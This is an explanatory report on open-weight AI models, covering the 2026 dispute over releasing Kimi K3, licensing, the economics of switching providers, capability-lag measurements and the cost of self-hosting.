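# Open-weight AI models: user control, the power to leave a provider, and the loss of safeguards

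## What open-weight models are and why they are disputed

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and with a small amount of code they are enough to run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on private servers, so a user of GPT or Claude can use the model through an app but can't download it. Meta helped popularise open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, as Krywko (2026) recounts in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, and Chinese companies now dominate the field.

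Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should publish the weights of their most capable models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the two main worries, which are that releasing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse and that withholding the weights of others might concentrate a great deal of power.

### The dispute of July 2026

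On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a cheap model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), ranked it behind the two strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and ahead of the other models the company had tested. Four days later Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government were again pushing for an effective ban on such models from China. In 2025 officials had considered several options, including putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that would effectively cut off US access without a licence. Another option was an executive order allowing US companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability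 for breaches. Colleagues who feared harm to innovation had blocked all these efforts, but some of them had since left.

The industry replied with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it that day, when the signatories included Meta, Microsoft and Perplexity. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and by 2 August the programmer Simon Willison put the total at 235 companies in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories asked policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. That defence was aimed at the administration, which, according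 to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), had backed open weights in general that week but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the K3 weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that banning US businesses from using them would do little for security because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

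Both sides opposed a ban and supported targeted legal measures against illicit distillation. They agreed that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. The signatories also conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", which is the reason Amodei gave for thinking open models potentially riskier than closed ones. But the signatories argued that openness helps outsiders build safeguards and helps defenders keep up with attackers, while Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely. They also disagreed about the burden of proof, with the letter calling for protections tied to demonstrated harms and Amodei wanting tests before release.

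Nearly everyone involved had money at stake. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that companies that build on other firms' models, such as the coding platform Replit, gain when those models are cheap. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its closed-model business. But financial interest alone is a poor predictor of who signed, since Google and OpenAI did so even though they also sell closed models.

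The administration's main policy, an August framework for reviewing new models before release, includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models once they are out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Policy on Chinese models remained unsettled. In November officials were considering whether to make US companies disclose their use of them, which AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes as a way to discourage reliance without new restrictions. By then Moonshot had released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

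### Running and changing a model

A language model produces text by arithmetic. Software splits the user's prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then combines these numbers with the model's weights in a series of layers, each of which has its own weights. K3 has 93 layers. The result is a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary, which has about 160,000 tokens in K3. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call this inference, and none of it requires contact with the developer.

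Running K3 takes a lot of hardware. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it uses only 104 billion of its weights for any one token, but the next token may need different ones, so the machine has to keep all of them quickly accessible. The download is 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per weight. Moonshot recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, which are chips specialised for this kind of arithmetic. Smaller open-weight models run on a single computer.

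Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. The user supplies new examples, such as text in a language that the original training data barely covered, and a training program adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples better. This takes far less computing power and skill than training a model from scratch, according to a 2024 report on open weights by the NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. Users can fine-tune a model to learn medical vocabulary or to stop refusing dangerous requests. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but they keep the resulting weights and can refuse customers.

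A hospital that wants a model to summarise patient records has three options. If it buys a closed service, the records go to the developer or a licensed partner, and the developer decides which requests the model will answer and when to retire it. If it uses a hosted open model, another company runs an open-weight model as a service. The records still leave the hospital and the host can still set rules, but the hospital can move its work to a different host that offers the same model. If it self-hosts, the hospital runs the weights on machines that it owns or rents and administers itself. It need not share the records with the developer, and the developer cannot see or moderate what the hospital does with the model. Because "open-weight" describes the model rather than how it is run, someone who chats with K3 on Moonshot's own website is using an open-weight model but has none of the independence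 that the weights make possible.

### Open source and licences

Open-weight is also a weaker term than open-source. An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how the developer made it, though Krywko notes that researchers and standards groups still disagree about how much of the training process this must include. The developer of an open-weight model can keep the training data and development history secret. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Krywko that organisations should therefore be cautious about models whose origins they cannot fully examine. Moonshot claims only that K3 is open-weight.

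Licences vary as well. A permissive licence lets people use, alter and resell software under minimal conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. In July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, under the standard permissive MIT licence with one added requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, still classes the modified licence as permissive in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*.

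Moonshot AI's K3 licence, which appears on the *Kimi-K3* download page, is more restrictive. A company that sells access to the model as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve months. Almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds that threshold, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Internal use is free for organisations of any size.

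A licence of this kind constrains a cloud company with a legal department and assets to lose, but it has very little effect on an anonymous user, because the model file works just as well for someone who ignores the terms.

### Why release runs in one direction

K3 was a closed model for eleven days. Between 16 and 27 July, people could use it only through Moonshot's own products, and the company could have kept it that way or changed its mind a year later. Since releasing the files on 27 July, Moonshot can still remove them from its page and keep its next model closed, but it cannot delete the copies that others have made. Deletion would also achieve little for Mixtral 8x7b, which the French company Mistral AI released through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another, with no central server to shut down.

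Timing matters so much in the dispute because a developer who waits can still release the model next month, but one who releases it and then learns of a dangerous ability cannot recall the published copies. Governments face the same problem. A ban on a published model could be nearly impossible to enforce, as Uko (2026) observed in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, and it would mainly restrict companies that obey the law. The NTIA added that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a release was a mistake may arrive only afterward.

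None of this shows that developers should keep models closed. Delaying a release also leaves everyone who would have used the model without it, and in 2024 NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on weights or to rule them out for good. Much of what users gain from open weights also depends on the release being permanent. A developer cannot take back published weights, even under pressure from a government or a new owner, whereas a closed provider can withdraw a model even after promising never to do so.

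Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in the sense that nobody can destroy all the copies, but large models need data centres, whose owners a court or ministry can find. The NTIA therefore expected takedown requests to work better against large, heavily used models than against small ones. Nobody can control a laptop-sized model once it is public. K3's developer cannot recall it either, though a determined state would have somewhat more power to restrict its use.

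### A scale of provider diversity

How independent a user is depends on how many parties could supply the model.

At one extreme, a single provider serves every user of a model. US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. That decision was enough to stop the work of any customer who had built only on those models.

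With several closed providers, the same customer could have moved to OpenAI or Google, but would have had to test everything again because the new model would have behaved differently. A government can also deal with a handful of companies one by one. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forlini and other reporters that his company had worked "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol that same month. Competition among closed providers protects a customer against one firm's policy, but much less against a policy that all of them adopt.

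Customers have more control when many hosts offer the same open model, because they can leave one host for another and keep the model. On the day Moonshot published the K3 weights, Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers selling access to the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, though most charged exactly what Moonshot did. The new licence weakens this control somewhat. Large hosts now need a contract with Moonshot, which gives Moonshot some say over them and might give the US government some too. Interconnected points out that US law may not clearly reach a company that merely downloads a file, but a contract with a Chinese firm is the sort of transaction that sanctions are designed to block.

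In the extreme case, every user is a possible provider. A user can be cut off from a model only if every party that can supply it refuses, or if someone with power over all of them makes them refuse. A user who has a copy of the weights and the machines to run it is one of those parties, so the others cannot cut the user off even if they all agree, and adding more providers would not make the user any harder to cut off. The same reasoning applies to safeguards. A rule that providers enforce, such as a refusal to help design a pathogen, stops a determined person only if every available provider enforces it, and someone who intends harm will not enforce it on their own copy.

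Few users can run a model of K3's size themselves, because few can assemble 64 accelerators. Most people use it through a hosting provider, though they have many to choose from. Smaller models and cheaper hardware let more users run a model themselves.

### Gradual disempowerment and the questions that follow

Some of the argument for open weights rests on a longer-term fear that people will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people keep these systems roughly in line with human interests both deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' labour has a reason to keep them healthy, educated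 and reasonably content, and it would have much less reason to do so if it lived on taxes from AI profits. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence shrink, and losses in one system spread to the others, as when companies use their growing wealth to shape law and public opinion. The paper argues that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes. It distinguishes this from the more familiar worry that a few humans will control AI and through it everyone else. Wide access to models bears most directly on the worry about control by a few, and it is much less obvious whether it also helps prevent gradual disempowerment.

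The dispute raises three questions. Does open release give people and governments real leverage over AI companies, and would that leverage last as AI takes over more work? Does it remove safeguards that closed providers can maintain, and if so, how much harm results? Does it also weaken closed providers' safeguards, because they loosen their rules to keep customers who could leave for an open model?

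## Leaving a provider as a source of bargaining power

A hospital that dislikes its AI provider's new terms can complain or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when a company, organisation or state they depend on gets worse. Voice is any attempt to change things from within, such as complaining, bargaining or voting. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, for example, users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. Exit means leaving for an alternative, such as cancelling a Claude contract and running Kimi K3 instead.

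Economists usually expect exit to discipline a bad provider, because losing customers means losing revenue. Hirschman warned that exit can also protect a bad provider from complaints. The customers who care most about quality notice a decline first and tend to complain most effectively. If they have an alternative, they also leave first, and the provider keeps the customers who make the least trouble. His example was the Nigerian state railway, which kept serving its customers badly even though trucks competed with it over long distances. The shippers who would have fought hardest for better trains had switched to trucks, and because the state covered the railway's losses, losing their business put little pressure on its managers.

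Large companies and governments with their own engineers are the customers best able to run an open-weight model. They also have enough influence to negotiate over how long a provider stores data or how much notice it gives before retiring a model. If they all leave, individual subscribers lose powerful allies. But Hirschman also thought that a complaint counts for more when the customer could leave. Open models therefore strengthen customers' complaints most when demanding customers could leave but stay, or move only part of their work.

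### What a provider can take

An outside option is the best result a party can get if it refuses the deal on offer. For the user of a closed model, it might be an open-weight model. The user will stay only if staying is worth at least as much as leaving, which limits what the provider can demand:

**most the provider can take = value of the closed service − (value of the open model − running cost − switching cost)**

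The left-hand side includes burdensome terms as well as the price. If the provider charges 30 and requires a data-sharing clause that the user would pay 15 to avoid, the total is 45.

Suppose a closed service is worth 100 to a user over a year. An open model would be worth 80, but running it would cost 15 (in hardware or a host's fees) and switching to it would cost another 10. Leaving is therefore worth 55 to the user, so the provider can take at most 45 of the 100 before the user would do better to leave. If a new release raises the value of the open model to 90, that limit falls to 35. If switching also becomes free, it falls to 25.

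Rearranged, the formula sets the limit on the provider's price equal to the closed service's lead in value, plus the running cost, plus the switching cost. In the last case, the lead is 10 and the running cost is 15, which gives 25. Software that cuts the switching cost by 10 therefore helps the user as much as an open model that is worth 10 more.

An open model gives the user bargaining power only if it is worth more than its costs and leaves the user better off than any other alternative. With the original costs of 25, an open model worth 20 would leave the user worse off than having no AI, so the provider could still take the full 100. If a rival closed company offers a deal that leaves the user with 60, an open model that leaves 55 adds no bargaining power for now. The open model would start to matter if the closed companies raised their prices together or a government ordered all of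 them to refuse the same customer.

The value of leaving also depends on how quickly the user can move. If the provider cuts the user off and moving takes three months, the user loses a quarter of the year's net benefit from the open model. Leaving is then worth about 39 instead of 55, and the provider can take up to 61. A user who has already tested a replacement avoids most of that loss. The user's bargaining power also depends on the provider knowing that the user can leave. If the provider wrongly believes the user is stuck and demands 60, the user leaves and both sides lose a deal they would have preferred.

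In the formula, a burden is anything the user dislikes, including a safeguard that protects someone else. Users can therefore bargain against good rules as well as bad ones.

### Users who never leave

Many AI companies post one price for everybody, so some people benefit from open models they will never use. Suppose that a provider has 100 users who each value its service at 100. Sixty of them could leave, as in the first example, and would do so if the provider charged more than 45. The other 40 have no alternative. Ignoring its own costs, the provider earns 4,000 if it charges 100 and keeps only the 40, and 4,500 if it charges 45 and keeps everyone. It therefore charges 45, which saves each of the 40 users 55.

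The result reverses if only 50 users can leave. Charging 100 to the 50 who are stuck brings in 5,000, so the provider raises its price and lets the others go. In this example, the stuck users benefit only if at least 55 of the 100 can leave. They also gain nothing if the provider can tell the two groups apart and charge them differently, as it can when it negotiates contracts with large customers individually.

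In *Open weights are quietly closing up*, Alderson bases the optimistic case on the theory of contestable markets, which holds that even a monopolist behaves competitively if a rival could easily enter. He concedes that the theory assumes almost no sunk costs and that training a frontier model is very expensive. Still, he expects that a huge number of people would switch if the leading labs raised their prices fivefold overnight, especially for less demanding work. He compares open models to generic drugs, which he says make the big pharmaceutical companies cut prices and concentrate on newer treatments.

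The history of generic drugs is less encouraging. Richard Frank and David Salkever (1997), in *Generic Entry and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals*, studied 32 drugs that lost patent protection in the 1980s and found that brand-name prices rose after generics arrived. The generics themselves became much cheaper. Brand-name prices probably rose because the buyers who cared about price switched, leaving the brand with loyal ones, as in the example where only 50 users can leave.

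### How far open models lag behind

The leverage an open model gives depends partly on how much worse it is than the best closed model. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time between a capability appearing in the best closed model and appearing in the best open-weight model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag between open-weight and closed models using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight release, the lag is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well and the day the weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared,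 so the lag had grown to 93 days. Earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind last July.

Using its own index, which combines many benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap in score is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a test of visual and spatial reasoning, based on photos of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models were about seven months behind. On cybersecurity, the leading open model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that it scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months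 earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses its own hacking tests to measure how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, it gave models 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application. It also tested them on simulated company networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* reported that the gap had "broadly held" on three new and better-defended networks.

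| Measured by | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, US models only | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
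| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of start and end dates. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a measurement on release day gives a smaller number than an average over several months. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service in October, before it published the weights, and using that earlier date would make the model look closer to the frontier. The estimates in the table could also be too low, because they all start from the closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

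The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models four to six months behind closed ones on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on private tests. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which probably explains part of the difference. Old tests can also make models look more alike than they are, because models that score near the top may still differ a great deal on harder work. SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks from the Llama 2 era, scaled so that the best result was 100, and found DeepSeek V3 at 94.1 and the closed GPT-4o at 95.5.

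In AISI's results, GLM-5.2 was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. No single number is correct for every use, but three to five months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for most general uses in late 2026, with a longer lag on long or unfamiliar tasks.

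### When a few months matter

The formula uses the difference in value to a particular user, which cannot be read directly from a lag in months. If a hospital wants summaries of routine records and last summer's models already write good ones, a better closed model adds little, and the hospital can bargain almost as if the open and closed models were equal. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, describes very large savings once an open model with a permissive licence can do a given task. The newsletter's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain a larger share of repetitive automation because of these savings.

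The difference is much larger for work at the edge of what AI can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. With that lag, the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open one can. In Mozilla's account, both kinds of model can do tasks of under eight hours and neither can do tasks of more than twelve, so the lag matters only for tasks in between. A company with work in that range has almost no open alternative today, though it may have one in four months.

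The boundary of that range also shifts towards longer and more valuable tasks if the lag stays constant while models keep improving, so users of open models always miss the newest ones. Mozilla's figures suggest that the lag will shrink. It estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch AI's averages give little support for this, since the group put the general lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

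A lag of months also matters when users compete with one another. A trading firm or a software company may lose business to a rival with a slightly better model, even if its own would have been excellent a year ago. In cybersecurity, the lag has some public benefit, because defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

A user who suddenly loses access to a provider is far better off with a seven-month-old model than with none. In that situation, the model's age matters less than whether the user has already tested it and found somewhere to run it.

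### Do users leave?

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examined what customers bought through OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection to this marketplace, so trying a different one takes very little work. Open models were about six times cheaper than closed ones, weighted by use, and scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2025, open models took an average of 13 weeks to match each new leading closed model on that test, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. Yet they handled only 21% of the tokens and earned only 4% of the revenue.

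Many customers were paying for a closed model when an open one was cheaper and better on the benchmarks. Nagle and Yue simulated what would happen if these customers switched, and found that average prices would fall by more than 70%. They estimate that the same switch across the whole market would have saved users about $24.8 billion in 2025. That is a large extrapolation from OpenRouter, which handled less than 1% of the market. The estimate also gives no value to anything the benchmarks don't measure. Alderson points out that large providers sign binding commitments on confidentiality and reliability, which a company may reasonably pay for. Nagle and Yue say they can't separate such reasons from switching costs, trust in a brand or reluctance to use foreign models.

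A 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData gives some idea of what makes it hard to switch to open models. Half of the developers used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. Projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Asked about their difficulties with open models, 27% of developers named infrastructure or computing costs, 24% maintenance and 23% the complexity of deployment. Only 17% said that the models performed too poorly. Developers who had given up on open models complained more than current users about operating them, but no more about cost. Mozilla has long campaigned for open-source software, and the findings are awkward for that cause. They suggest that better open models alone will not give most companies a credible threat to leave, because much of the obstacle is the expense and difficulty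 of running them and switching to them.

Open-weight models account for a much larger share of usage than they did at the time of Nagle and Yue's study. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), they handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the last full week of November 2026. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports a similar shift at a competing service, Vercel's AI Gateway, where open-weight models' share reached 56% in August. Much of this usage has gone to Chinese models, which handled 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

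Most of that shift was new work going disproportionately to open models, rather than exit in Hirschman's sense, where customers leave a provider. OpenRouter's total traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens a week to 250 trillion over the same period, so closed models' traffic rose about fifteenfold, from roughly 3.7 trillion tokens a week to 55 trillion, even as their share fell sharply. Much of the growth came from agents, programs that call a model many times to finish one task. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money spent on the platform. Since total spending there grew more than eightfold between January and November, their revenue from it must have risen at least sixfold.

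Customers seem to be dividing their work, sending large volumes of low-value tasks to open models and paying more for closed ones where quality matters. This puts them in a good position to bargain. A company that runs half its tasks on an open model has already done much of the work of switching, so it can credibly threaten to move more. It can also still complain to the closed provider, because it remains a customer.

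How much a customer saves by moving depends heavily on the model. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. The discount is smaller among the most capable models. In September, Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model. Open models can also become more expensive. DeepSeek at least doubled its price for output in August, though its customers could look for another host.

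Data from marketplaces such as OpenRouter probably overstate how easily the average customer can leave, since these marketplaces make switching simple and attract people who want to compare models. The data also exclude anyone who runs a model privately or buys directly from a provider. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls the available measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise". He reports that one hosting company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models alone, more than OpenRouter's total traffic.

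The evidence is weakest for the claim that matters most to users who stay, that open models force closed providers to charge less. Average prices per token on OpenRouter fell by 84% between January and November 2026, but a customer who moves from a closed model to a cheap open one lowers the average without any provider cutting its prices. Agents also lower it, because they reread the same text many times and providers charge about an eighth as much for text they have already stored. Nagle and Yue found that prices within each family of models stayed roughly constant during their five months of data, although cheap open alternatives were available throughout. Closed providers may have offered better models at the same price instead, or judged that few customers would leave. Separating these explanations would require data on how closed providers change their prices and terms after a strong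 open release, compared with periods without one.

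## What the holder of a model's weights controls

A customer may want a model's weights even if open models never make closed ones cheaper, because whoever runs a model can switch it off, read what users type into it and change how it behaves. Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es that open weights divide this control among the developer, the site that distributes the files, anyone who fine-tunes the model and the company that builds it into a product. How much control a user has depends on who runs the model and which power the user cares about.

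| Power | Closed service | Hosted open model | Self-hosted open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued access | Provider can end it | One host can end it, but others may offer the same model | Lasts while the user has a copy and a machine |
| A fixed version | Until the provider updates or retires it | While some host still finds it worth running | Indefinite |
| Privacy | Provider receives the data | Host receives the data | Data stays on machines the user administers |
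| Inspection | Inputs and outputs only | Anyone can study the published files, but not easily confirm that the host runs them | All the weights, but rarely the training data |
| Modification | Only what the provider sells | Only what the host accepts | Anything the user can afford |
| Improvement over time | Provider supplies it | Depends on new open releases | Depends on new open releases and the user's own training |

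Some of these powers are weaker than they look. A self-hoster who rents machines can lose them when the lease ends. Two hosts can run the same model and get different results if one has compressed the weights further to save memory or set up its software badly. Moonshot publishes a tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, to detect such differences. Self-hosting also makes the user responsible for security, and a hospital with a badly protected server may leak more records than a large cloud company would.

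Modifying a model takes fairly little hardware, at least for smaller models. Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. They stored the original weights at four bits each, left them unchanged, and trained a much smaller set of added weights.

A customer of a closed service can decide which data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval, even without holding the weights. Buytaert points out that a model can write a command to delete a database, but the command runs only if the surrounding software lets it.

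### The property argument

The blogger Scott Alexander made a broad case for these powers in August 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* he wrote that open weights are "the only way an AI can truly be the user's property". Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, in his view, only let people use a model temporarily and under corporate rules. If AI becomes central to economic life, he thinks open weights could make the difference between living as "free yeomen" and living as "corporate serfs". (A yeoman was a farmer with his own land, while a serf worked a lord's land on the lord's terms.)

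Alexander calls himself neutral on open weights. He doubts they will last, because he expects governments to ban them after the first serious AI-assisted attack. He would still let their defenders try, given how much people stand to gain.

The claim about property holds up fairly well. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré listed eleven standard elements of ownership in his essay *Ownership* (1961), including the rights to possess a thing, use it, manage it, earn income from it and keep it without a time limit. A customer of a closed model has a right to use it only while the contract lasts. Someone who self-hosts Kimi K3 has nearly all of the rights above, though the licence restricts large companies that sell access. Like the owner of a book, the holder cannot stop other people from having their own copies. Honoré's list also includes a duty not to use the thing harmfully, which is hard to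 enforce against an anonymous holder.

The word "only" is harder to defend, and Alexander weakens the claim later in the essay by saying that other routes exist but are "fewer and harder". Google, for example, sells a version of its closed Gemini model that runs inside a customer's building without an internet connection. The customer gets privacy and some protection against being cut off, but cannot inspect or freely alter the weights, and depends on the contract for everything else.

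Alexander also says that people who have an open model can use it but not improve on it, which is why he fears open weights less than he did in 2016. This is true of most individuals but less true of companies. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, and reports that its score on the company's test of long coding tasks rose from about 56% to 61%. Anyone with the K3 files and enough computing power could have attempted something similar. The US company Cursor did this with an earlier Kimi model, K2.5, which it used as the base for its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026.

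### What it costs to run a model

A yeoman owned the land as well as the crops. The equivalent for AI is the hardware, and its cost depends mainly on how much memory the weights take up:

**memory for the weights = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8**

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion weights (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). At four bits each, they need 1.4 terabytes. A model with 35 billion weights needs 17.5 gigabytes, one-eightieth as much.

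The true figures are somewhat higher, because K3's 1.56-terabyte download also contains a scaling factor for each block of weights and other components, such as the one that processes images. The machine also needs spare memory for the text it is working on. The smallest officially supported setup is one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, according to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), a guide from the cloud company Hyperstack. K3.1 Pro has the same number of weights, so it should need about the same hardware.

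Such a server has about 2.1 terabytes of memory on its chips. The UK retailer Scan lists one for pre-order at £540,000 (*PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System*), while Servermall lists a similar machine in stock at €1.16 million before tax (*NVIDIA DGX B300*). Rental prices vary even more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 per chip per hour in late November, or about $63,000 a month for eight chips. The cheapest offer in GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* in September was $3.51, or about $20,500 a month.

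K3 also runs on older chips. The day after Moonshot published it, Hyperstack got it running on 32 H100 chips, which are not on the official list, for $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month. At that rate, the cloud company can take the machines back when it needs them.

The 35-billion-weight model fits on a single consumer graphics card. The largest such cards have 32 gigabytes of memory, which leaves about 14 free once the model is loaded. GPUTable's cheapest rental offer for one of them, the RTX 5090, was 13.8 cents an hour, or about $100 a month. A computer with such a card costs a few thousand dollars, and many people already own a laptop that can run the model.

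A university, a hospital group, a ministry or a medium-sized company can therefore afford to run the best open model, though it would also have to pay for electricity and maintenance staff. A household or a village clinic can't afford it. Sharing a server greatly reduces the cost per person. If one rented server could handle the work of 1,000 employees, it would cost $63 per employee per month at November's price.

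Even organisations that can afford a server may have trouble justifying it. Moonshot AI charged $15 per million output tokens for K3 at launch, so $63,000 would buy 4.2 billion output tokens, ignoring the cost of input. An organisation that uses much less than that pays extra to host the model itself, and gets control in return. Tom's Hardware's *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (2026) concluded that few organisations could run K3 at scale, since it needs the same kind of hardware as the leading closed models.

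The cheaper ways to run K3 all have drawbacks. Featherless, a hosting company that benefits when customers don't buy their own machines, describes compressed versions as small as 466 gigabytes. Eight of the largest consumer cards could hold only about half of that, and the company says that versions below about 861 gigabytes no longer behave like the original model. Keeping the weights in ordinary computer memory is slow. K3 reads about 52 gigabytes of weights for each token, so with memory that delivers 576 gigabytes a second it can produce at most 11 tokens a second, and fewer in practice. In the discussion on Moonshot AI's download page, one user recommended linking 16 of Nvidia's small DGX Spark desktop computers for about $100,000, but had not yet got K3 running that way.

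### Small personal models

Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, thinks people should own small models. He worries that when a company replaces a worker with AI, the worker's pay goes to the AI provider. He also dislikes how much control users give up. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, he notes that providers retire models people rely on and hide how their models work, including the reasoning a model writes before it answers and how it carries information between sessions.

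Running an open model locally solves much of the control problem, but Raffel doubts that it would protect anyone's job. An employer who can cheaply hand work to an AI has no extra reason to keep a worker who owns one. He therefore proposes models trained to work for one person. A "Colin model" would reproduce his voice and reflect his tastes, and it would make him more valuable because others could access it only by working with him.

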